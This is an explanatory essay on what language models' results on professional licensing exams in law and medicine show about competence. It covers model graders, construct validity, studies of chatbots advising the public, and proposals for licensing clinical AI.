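The three models in the table agreed with one another much more than the three examiners did. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the models reached 0.77 and the examiners 0.36. Without the disputed answers, the models reached 0.79 and the examiners 0.73. The models' higher agreement therefore came mostly from their similar reading of one gap in the rules. It doesn't show that they graded more correctly, and if the exam board shared A's view, the models would pass candidates who should fail. Adding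 more model graders wouldn't reveal the problem. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 15 answers. A tester can handle a gap in the rules by asking the board for a ruling or by reporting the verdict under both readings.

Some graders had simpler faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Three such scores can only total 10.5, 14.5, 18.5 or 22.5, so a candidate would need 7.5 on at least two questions to pass. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 or 8 because the conclusion was right, even when it identified the reasoning as wrong or incomplete.

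### Brazil's written exam

*LegalScore* (2025) explains that nobody can practise law in Brazil without passing the bar association's exam. Candidates who pass an 80-question multiple-choice test then take a written exam in one of seven areas of law, which they choose when they register. They draft a legal document for 5 points and answer four questions for 1.25 points each. The pass mark is 6 out of 10.

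The Brazilian marking scheme is more detailed than the Thai one. In one criminal law question, the first part is worth 0.65 points, including 0.10 for citing the right article. Brazilian examiners therefore know how many points to deduct for a missing citation, while the Thai examiners had to decide for themselves.

Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira (2025), in *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs*, turned three recent sittings into a benchmark called OAB-Bench. It contains 21 exams, one for each of the seven areas in each sitting. OpenAI's o1 graded the answers using the official scheme.

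The researchers also checked o1's grading on three papers by human candidates. It gave 9.80 to a paper with an official score of 10 and matched the official 8.15 on another, although its scores for individual questions differed. But it gave 7.50 to a paper that had officially passed with 6.10. This was the only one of the three near the pass mark, where an error of 1.4 points could easily turn a fail into a pass. The last column of the table shows how many exams each model would have passed if all of o1's scores were 1.4 points too high.

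| Model | Average, of 10 | Exams passed, of 21 | Passed if all scores were 1.4 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.93 | 21 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 6.87 | 18 | 9 |
| Sabiá-3 | 6.55 | 16 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5.21 | 5 | 0 |

*Averages and passes from Pires and colleagues. Last column calculated from their scores.*

The last column is a pessimistic case, since o1 did not grade too generously on the other two papers. Even in that case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would pass most exams, while the results for GPT-4o and Sabiá-3 depend heavily on the grader.

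A tester also has to choose the area of law in advance, as human candidates do. Qwen2.5-72B failed 16 of the 21 exams but passed at least one area in every sitting. A tester who picked the area after seeing the scores could report that the model had passed all three sittings.

Newer models score higher. *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) gives averages of 9.05 for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.73 for GPT-5.2 and 7.49 for Sabiá-4, but no pass counts. With an average of 9.05 over 21 exams, Gemini can have failed at most four, and probably failed none or very few. Maritaca AI, the company behind the report, makes the Sabiá models and created OAB-Bench, though its own model didn't come first.

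### A grader that passed failing papers

All three exam papers used to check the Brazilian grader had officially passed, so the check didn't test whether it recognises a fail. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) provide evidence on this from Poland in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*. They gave three models the 2025 exam used to select members of the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. It isn't a licensing exam, because candidates are already qualified lawyers, but it has an official pass mark, and the real examining committee marked the models' papers.

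GPT-4.1 got 74% on the multiple-choice test. In the written part, which required a full judgment on a case, it got 37 of 100 points and needed 50. The committee would have disqualified all three models anyway, because the rules also require a judgment without fundamental errors.

| Model | Committee | GPT-4o as grader |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 |

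*Points out of 100 for the written judgment, from Karp and colleagues. The pass mark is 50.*

Even with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, GPT-4o would have given every paper a comfortable pass. It gave almost the same marks to GPT-4.1 and to Bielik, a small Polish model whose paper the committee considered far worse. The committee and GPT-4o disagreed most on the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave all three models 0 points and GPT-4o gave each 28. The models had cited articles that don't exist or don't apply, in language that looked professional at first glance.

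The committee knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made it harsher, though Karp and colleagues report that its members denied this. Bias seems unlikely to explain gaps of 51 to 77 points, especially since specific legal errors account for much of the difference. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might grade better, but a tester can't assume that. A sensible check is to give the grader papers that official examiners failed, including some just below the pass mark.

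### Clinical skills exams

Medical students and doctors often take an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE). Candidates move between stations, where an examiner marks them on tasks such as questioning an actor playing a patient, explaining a diagnosis or performing a procedure.

A language model can attempt only some parts of exams that include practical tests. *Analysis of OSCE-based clinical competency assessment among critical care medicine residents* describes an exam at the end of specialist training in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, where doctors need at least 80 of 100 points at each of seven stations. One station includes resuscitation and putting a breathing tube into the windpipe. A text model can describe these procedures but can't perform them, so under the official rule it would fail the exam regardless of its scores at the other stations.

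The pass mark can be hard to reproduce too. Under the borderline regression method, which *How to set the bar in competency-based medical education* describes, examiners give every candidate a checklist score and an overall rating at each station. The organisers fit a straight line that predicts the checklist score from the rating. If the line has intercept $a$ and slope $b$, and $g$ is the rating for a borderline performance, then

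$$\text{station pass mark} = a + b\,g.$$

With $a = 20$, $b = 20$ and a borderline rating of 2, the pass mark is 60. A tester can't calculate the pass mark from one model's performance, because the line depends on all the candidates' scores.

Shulruf, Adelstein and colleagues (2018), in *Borderline grades in high stakes clinical examinations*, say that scores vary more between examiners than between students, and that examiners are often reluctant to fail anyone. A model's narrow pass with one examiner would therefore be weak evidence of competence.

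Finally, the marking criteria may be secret. A Korean candidate failed a clinical skills exam with 717.897 points, just short of the required 718, and passed only 5 of the 10 stations when 6 were required, fnnews reported in January 2026. The candidate asked for the scoring elements and cut-offs of the failed stations, but the Seoul Administrative Court ruled in November 2025 that the exam institute could withhold them.

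The court reasoned that, because the institute reuses material from a question bank, publishing the criteria would lead future candidates to prepare only for them, and that rewriting them every year would cost too much. The court also accepted that some subjectivity in marking is unavoidable and feared that publication would cause constant disputes. Keeping the criteria secret makes it less likely that models have seen them in training, but it prevents outside researchers from rebuilding the exam.

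Researchers therefore use teaching cases or write their own. Liang, Qiu and colleagues converted published teaching materials into 1,638 simulated encounters in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases* (2026). The model under test plays the doctor and starts with little more than the patient's main complaint. A second model plays the patient, a third supplies the results of examinations and tests, and a fourth checks the finished encounter against a list of criteria from the original materials. Twelve clinicians reviewed 100 of these encounters and rated the simulation highly, including the fourth model's grading.

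GPT-5.5 did best, meeting 60.4% of the criteria on average, while the best specialised medical model met 40.0%. Giving GPT-5.5 several attempts or having several copies work as a team raised its score by less than one point on a subset of the cases. Liang and colleagues conclude that models aren't yet reliable enough for clinical practice. GPT-5.5 does leave out many steps that medical teachers look for, but the test has no pass mark, and a competent doctor might skip some of those steps too. Scores from trainees on the same cases would make 60.4% much easier to interpret.

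How a model compares with people can also depend on what the examiners score. *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education* describes a study in which ChatGPT and junior emergency doctors took the same kind of exam. ChatGPT was at least as good as the doctors at taking a history and writing records, but the doctors had better consultations overall.

Other simulations are much less demanding. In *Large language model used to simulate psychiatric OSCE scenarios*, Geng, Webster and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini four written scenarios with no patient to talk to. The model averaged 49 to 53 of 100 points, and about 40 when the instructions included distractions such as a glowing rubber duck on the examiner's desk. A third-year medical student marked the answers, and the study sets no pass mark. The checklist for one scenario awards 4 points for infection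 control, such as hand washing, which a chatbot can only say it has done.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) uses a more realistic design, in which psychiatrists play the patients in live text consultations without knowing which of two models they are talking to. Independent raters then score the transcripts, using criteria drawn partly from PACES, a British clinical exam for physicians. A good score still wouldn't be equivalent to passing PACES, because the cases are different and the model doesn't have to physically examine anyone.

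## What a pass says about professional competence

When a new doctor passes a licensing exam, patients can reasonably assume that the doctor is ready to start work. That assumption relies on the score reflecting what the doctor knows, the knowledge reflecting a wider ability to handle professional problems, and that ability showing in practice. A model could pass by a wide margin, on questions it has never seen, and still lack the wider ability or fail to show it in practice. A tester therefore has to consider construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people take it to measure, separately for models and for humans.

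### Kane's argument for licensing exams

Michael Kane, who was director of research for the National Conference of Bar Examiners, defines competence in *The Role of Licensure Tests* (The Bar Examiner) as the ability to use professional knowledge, skill and judgment to solve the kinds of problems that arise in practice. The most direct test would be to watch each candidate handle a large, representative sample of those problems.

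Kane considers this impractical in a field as broad as law. Cases can take months, mistakes could harm real clients, and a candidate who does well on one task may do badly on a similar one, so examiners would have to watch each candidate do many tasks. He cites a three-year attempt by the National Board of Medical Examiners to assess students at the bedside. When two observers rated the same student in different situations, they agreed no better than chance.

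He also sees serious problems with treating the score as a prediction of later performance. Nobody has a good overall measure of how well lawyers serve their clients. Candidates who fail can't practise, so researchers can't compare their work with that of candidates who passed.

Licensing exams therefore test what Kane calls critical competencies, areas of knowledge and skill in which a serious gap would make it hard to practise effectively. The argument then has three steps:

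1. Marking turns the candidate's answers into a score.
2. The score shows how well the candidate has mastered the critical competencies, including the parts that this paper didn't ask about.
3. Mastery of these competencies, or the lack of it, shows whether the candidate is ready to practise.

The third step works better for fails than for passes. A lawyer who doesn't know contract law puts clients at risk, but knowing it doesn't make someone a good negotiator. Kane therefore describes the tested competencies as necessary but not sufficient.

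A language model has only its exam result, whereas human candidates must also meet other requirements that help cover what the exam doesn't test. Teachers observe students for years and can set projects that take months. Many professions also require supervised work, and some check candidates' records for dishonesty. Even after licensing, a practitioner who harms clients can lose the licence.

A fail is also weaker evidence of incompetence for a model than for a person. A person who fails the law section would probably give clients bad legal advice, but a model with the same score might do well with a search tool, or might have given correct answers in a format the scoring program couldn't read.

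But two of Kane's practical objections are weaker for models. A tester can give a model hundreds of realistic cases without putting any client at risk, and can observe models that failed the exam as well as those that passed. Researchers can therefore test more directly for models than for people whether exam results predict professional performance.

### Exam scores and patient outcomes

There is some evidence that patients do better when their human doctors have higher exam scores. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied 150,907 patients treated by 1,744 physicians in Pennsylvania hospitals from 2017 to 2019. The patients had a heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia, a stroke or chronic lung disease. The researchers adjusted for the patients' age and other illnesses, and for some characteristics of the physicians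 and hospitals.

Patients' odds of dying in hospital were 6% lower for each additional standard deviation in their physician's average score on the US licensing exams (95% confidence interval 1% to 11%). About 2.7% of the patients died, so 6% lower odds would mean a death rate of about 2.5%, or one fewer death for every 640 patients. Differences between physicians accounted for about 5% of the variation in mortality, and differences between hospitals for 12%.

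An earlier study of the same data found a similar effect. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024), from a medical education blog, raises several objections to that study. Exam fees funded the research, and its authors worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners, as did researchers on the newer study. Outside groups cannot check the results because they don't have the scores. Hospital patients see many doctors, so it is hard to attribute a patient's outcome to one of them. Since high scorers get into better training programmes, that training may explain their patients' outcomes.

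Abulela and colleagues' statistical model accounts better for differences between hospitals, but not for the last two problems. Another of its results also calls for caution. Patients of physicians who had trained abroad had 17% lower odds of dying than patients of American graduates, a larger difference than the one associated with a standard deviation in exam score. Either the foreign graduates were considerably better doctors, or the analysis left out something about who treats which patients.

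Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, found a similar link for a specialist certification exam, which doctors take after their licensing exams. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays by older Americans and accounted for differences between hospitals. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. With an overall seven-day death rate of 3.5%, that is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. Within 30 days, they were 3.5% less likely to die.

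Supervisors had also rated these doctors at the end of their training, and those ratings were not associated with any of the outcomes. This is a good argument for exams, at least for comparing people who have completed the same kind of training. But several of the authors worked for the board that runs the exam, which is a similar conflict of interest.

Neither study shows that a high-scoring model would treat patients well. All the doctors had qualified, so the studies compare higher scores with lower ones, not passes with fails. A doctor's high score may also partly reflect diligence or good teaching, which would help the doctor at work in other ways, but a model can get the same score without either.

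### Four Spanish exams

García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, examined whether a model's score can mean the same as a human's. They used Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialty training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy, which had 839 valid four-option items.

Like the Indian exams behind MedMCQA, these exams rank candidates for training places and don't grant a licence. According to *GPT-4o and OpenAI o1 Performance*, a study of the medical exam held a year earlier, 13,711 candidates competed for 9,007 places, and the exam counted for 90% of their final grade. Candidates earn 3 points for a correct answer and lose 1 for a wrong one.

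The researchers tested 12 configurations: GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, each with a neutral prompt and an expert prompt. Each configuration answered the exams once. The best, GPT-5.2 at high effort with the neutral prompt, got 795 items (94.8%) right.

| Exam | Items | Best configuration | Average candidate | Correlation of item difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
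| Medicine | 203 | 99.5% | 67.7% | 0.30 |
| Nursing | 220 | 90.5% | 61.7% | 0.38 |
| Psychology | 210 | 92.4% | 55.2% | 0.49 |
| Pharmacy | 206 | 97.1% | 65.6% | 0.38 |

*From García-Hidalgo and colleagues. Candidates' scores leave out questions they didn't answer. The correlations compare candidates with all 12 configurations.*

The nursing score probably understates what GPT-5.2 knows, because the researchers gave the models the images for the medical exam but not for nursing or pharmacy. The published counts imply that at least nine of GPT-5.2's 21 nursing mistakes were on ten image questions.

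#### Which questions were hard

The main analysis compared the share of candidates who answered each item correctly with the share of model configurations that did, using the 828 items with complete data. The correlation was 0.40. It would be 1 if humans and models ranked the items identically by difficulty, and about 0 if there were no relationship.

Some of the mismatch is unavoidable because all 12 configurations answered the same 668 items correctly, and those items can't be ranked by how hard they are for the models. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated models for which the same items are hard as for humans, but which are better at every item by the same amount. With as many correct answers as the real models, the simulated models had a correlation of 0.63 with the human candidates. The real models therefore differ from people in which questions are hard for them, as well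 as in how many they get right.

This weakens the second step of Kane's argument. People usually learn the basics first, so a student who answers a hard question correctly has probably mastered the easier material around it. Models don't necessarily learn in that order. Pass marks also depend on panels' estimates of what a minimally competent human would get right, so a model at the pass mark may have different strengths and weaknesses from a human with the same score.

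In this study, though, the differences were mostly in the models' favour. All 12 configurations correctly answered 147 items that fewer than half of the candidates got right, about three times as many such items as in the simulation. A regulator would worry much more about a model that knew about rare diseases but lacked basic knowledge. The researchers found no item that at least 80% of candidates got right and most configurations got wrong.

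#### Wrong options and surface cues

The researchers also checked which wrong options the models chose. The models picked the wrong option most popular with human candidates in 63.7% of their 672 mistakes. If they had chosen wrong options in the same proportions as the candidates did, the figure would have been 64.9%, so there is no clear difference. Models and people may share some misconceptions, or some wrong options may simply be more plausible than others.

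On another set of 147 items, which partly overlaps with the first, the candidates' most common answer was wrong. Candidates got 24.4% of these items right on average, while the models got 79.5%. The models got 96.2% of the remaining items right, so the questions that misled people were harder for the models too.

To test whether surface cues gave away the answers, García-Hidalgo and colleagues trained a simple program to pick answers using only features such as the length and position of the options. It got 34.4% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Always choosing the longest option did about as well, at 34.6%. Once the researchers had adjusted for how hard people found the items, the models weren't clearly better on those the program could solve. Cues this weak can't explain a score of 94.8%. But the test covered only a few kinds of cue and couldn't detect whether the models had seen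 similar questions in training.

The researchers also used Claude models to classify the explanations GPT-5.2 gave for 238 correct answers. The models classified 59% as factual recall and 35% as clinical reasoning, though clinical reasoning made up 62% on the medical exam. No clinician checked these labels, and a model's explanation may not match how the model reached its answer.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues warn against treating high model scores as equivalent to human evidence of competence, and they don't claim to have measured clinical performance. Their results are strong evidence that the models can answer most of the questions on these exams, but don't show how the models would do with patients.

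### Members of the public using chatbots

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when ordinary people use a model with the relevant medical knowledge. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones and pneumonia, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario.

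The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly internet search. Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Each group provided 600 responses.

The models did well at naming conditions when they received the full text of each scenario. They were much less reliable at choosing the level of care.

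| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one to a user | Chose the right level of care, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

*From Bean and colleagues.*

People who used these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The group without a model was no worse at choosing the level of care and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

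Much of the loss happened before the model had mentioned a relevant condition. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read in detail, the user's first message left out important information. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes one participant who reported severe stomach pains but not where they were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones.

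Accuracy also suffered because users apparently couldn't tell which of the models' suggestions were correct. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Users' final lists were hardly more accurate, at 38.7%.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two users described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, GPT-4o told one to rest in a dark room and the other to go to an emergency department.

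#### Objections to the study

Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford University, told The New York Times, whose article The Star republished, that people may describe made-up symptoms differently from their own. The models are also old, since participants took part between August and October 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson said that current ChatGPT models are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question, which is relevant to the main failure but comes from the company's own data. Bean and colleagues agree that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether users would benefit.

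The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, and users listed only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that listed more would have had more chances to be right.

Users with medical training can do much better. In a randomised trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 34 students with access to a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for 34 students without one. In one case, a rare blood vessel disease, none of the students without a model got it right. A model's knowledge can therefore help a user who knows what to ask and can judge the reply, but the result for one group of users doesn't apply to another.

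#### Exam questions as a predictor

Bean and colleagues also compared their results with the models' scores on 236 licensing exam questions from MedQA about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models usually got more than 60% right, roughly the human pass mark, and nearly always scored higher than users did on the scenarios with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

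Across the 30 combinations of model and scenario, exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. Kane says such a comparison can't be made properly for human candidates, because those who fail never practise. The result is only weak evidence that exams don't predict usefulness, because the study had three models and some scenarios had very few matching questions. The tinnitus scenario had six, so one answer changed the score by 17 points.

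GPT-4o replaced the human participants as the patient in 300 conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7% of them, far more often than the people had. Its results for individual scenarios also predicted theirs poorly. Tests with simulated patients may therefore overstate how well a model would do with the public.

A medical licensing exam leaves out the stage at which a patient first puts the problem into words. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the preformulation gap. A doctor in a clinic has to find the important symptoms by asking the patient, but an exam question already contains them, usually in medical terms, because its author knew the diagnosis.

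*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) concludes from evidence like this that models don't lack knowledge. That seems too generous to the three models in Bean and colleagues' study, which were poor at deciding how urgent a case was, with or without a user. Even when given the full scenario, they chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average.

An exam format can also make a model look less safe than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a study that found models underestimated the urgency of some cases. The researchers gave newer models similar cases, both in the earlier study's exam-style format and as ordinary patient messages, and concluded that the format was partly responsible for the failures. Tests of how a model will handle patients' messages should therefore present cases in that form.

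### Tests of professional work

Some researchers try to measure professional competence more directly by testing models on the work itself. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), by Sun, Han and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, including finance, law and engineering. More than 250 experts helped develop it, and many of the tasks are projects that had taken them days or weeks to complete. The AI agent works on a virtual computer with the software a professional would use, and a program checks the finished files against the expert's version or a list of criteria.

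In the June 2026 results, the best system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, scored below 50% on the easiest tier and below 10% on the hardest. On average, the main systems fully completed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of computer tasks. Stronger models have come out since, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

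Sun and colleagues say that an agent that passes would be ready for sustained work in the profession. This claim is more plausible than it would be for a multiple-choice exam, because the benchmark's tasks are much closer to the job. But the benchmark accepts only tasks whose results can be checked objectively. The researchers would reject "design a role-playing game with monsters", for example, but accept a request to reproduce an existing game, since a program can compare the two versions. Licensing exams have the same limitation. Kane notes that they concentrate on skills that examiners can measure consistently, which leaves out much of what a lawyer does with clients.

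A low score doesn't show that an agent is below the licensing standard. A licence requires only entry-level competence, and a newly qualified professional might also fail many projects that took an expert weeks.

Tests of professional work can also measure less than they appear to. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua and Na, 2026) analysed cases from three popular benchmarks, GDPval, OfficeQA Pro and APEX-SWE, and found that the scoring in all three covered less than the tasks asked for. If a task asks for a report but the scoring checks only its figures, a high score is not evidence that the report as a whole is good.

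Hua and Na recommend stating four things about every benchmark: the activity it represents, the setting, the work product it requires and the result it scores. Their scheme is also useful for licensing exams. In Shin's test of XLaw-JP-27B, the activity was judging legal statements, the setting included a search program, the product was a set of answers, and the score measured how well they matched the official key. Described this way, the test gives no reason to expect that the model could run a trial.

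### Exams as a public standard, and licences for AI

Benchmarks such as KMMLU-Pro and JMed48k use licensing exams because the exams are an established public standard. This is useful because a public authority chose the content and the pass rule before anyone tested the model, so the developer can't adjust them to suit its product. People outside AI research also understand what passing the exam requires of a human.

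Licensing exams exist partly to provide an independent judgment of competence. Margolis and colleagues report a common criticism of leaving that judgment to professional schools, which is that the schools have a financial incentive to keep students who pay tuition. AI companies have at least as strong an incentive to present their models as competent. An outside exam with a fixed rule for passing is a useful check on them, even if it covers only part of the job.

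Other researchers first want evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks in which only 53.4% offered any such evidence. They also warn that a test may cover too little of the ability, as when a medical exam leaves out talking to patients, or that something unrelated to the ability may affect the score, such as a clue in the options or a model's habit of ignoring the answer format.

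A tester can show that a model meets the regulator's standard for written pharmacy knowledge by applying the official rule to a complete and uncontaminated exam, but needs evidence from the job to claim that the model can do a pharmacist's work. Testers should not have to prove that the exam predicts outcomes before they report a pass, because that evidence is modest even for human doctors. However, human doctors also have years of supervised training in addition to passing the exam.

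One proposal is to license clinical AI in a similar way, with an exam followed by a period of supervised use. The exam would screen out models with serious knowledge gaps before they reached patients. Supervised use would then test whether the model asks the right questions, notices emergencies and hands difficult cases to a doctor.

The supervised period would have to be long enough to reveal rare mistakes. If a model makes a serious mistake in a fraction $e$ of cases, and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing none in $n$ cases is

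$$(1-e)^n.$$

If a model makes one serious mistake per 1,000 cases on average, the chance that it makes none is 37% over 1,000 cases and drops to 5% only after about 3,000. A model used in many hospitals could reach 3,000 cases much faster than a trainee doctor, but its mistakes could go unnoticed unless doctors reviewed every case carefully.

That kind of supervision may be harder than it sounds. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who used a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Radiologists with AI assistance showed a similar pattern on chest X-rays. If doctors often reject good advice, they may also accept bad advice, so a regulator would need to test both the model and the supervising doctors.

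Updates are a further difficulty because a company can replace a model overnight, whereas a doctor keeps the same licence for decades because skills usually change slowly. Rerunning the exam on the new version takes little effort, but repeating 3,000 supervised cases takes far more, and a regulator would have to decide how large a change makes repeating them necessary.

A licence could also cover a narrower role, such as checking prescriptions for a pharmacist. Researchers have proposed a similar assistive role for models in reactor operation. For people, Kane notes that assessing performance directly is most practical when the licence covers a limited range of tasks. A narrow licence for a model would likewise need fewer kinds of supervised cases, and a qualified person would remain responsible for the rest of the work.

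### Whether subject minimums strengthen the inference

Any extra condition makes an exam stricter. It strengthens the inference from a pass only if competent candidates are more likely to meet the condition than incompetent ones. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{meets minimum} \mid \text{adequate})}{P(\text{meets minimum} \mid \text{inadequate})}.$$

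On a 20-item law section with a minimum of 40%, a model that knows 60% of the law will meet the minimum about 98% of the time, and one that knows 30% will meet it about 23% of the time, if the items are independent. Meeting the minimum therefore multiplies the odds that a model is the better of the two by about 4.3. If both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it is the better one rises from 50% to 81%.

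The minimum is much less useful for detecting smaller differences. A model that knows 55% of the law meets it 94% of the time, and one that knows 45% meets it 75% of the time. If both models are equally likely at first, a pass raises the odds that it was the stronger one by a factor of only about 1.26, which takes the probability from 50% to 56%. The minimum is good for detecting a large gap, like the one o3-mini apparently had in Korean pharmacy law, but meeting it doesn't show that a model knows a subject well.

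Subject minimums fit Kane's view of exams as tests of necessary competencies. A conjunctive rule requires a minimum score in each subject, so a pass is better evidence of broad knowledge than the same total under a compensatory rule, which lets strong subjects offset weak ones. But minimums don't strengthen the inference from exam knowledge to professional practice. A model that passes every subject may still be bad at getting information from a patient.

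Which subjects a model needs to pass also depends on what it will be used for. Someone who uses a model only to check for dangerous drug combinations may not care that it failed pharmacy law, but a 40% minimum in pharmacology would be far too low for that job. Regulators can accept such a low minimum for people partly because candidates must also meet other requirements. A hospital that buys a model for one task should therefore set its own minimum for the knowledge the task requires, and test that knowledge with many more than 20 questions.
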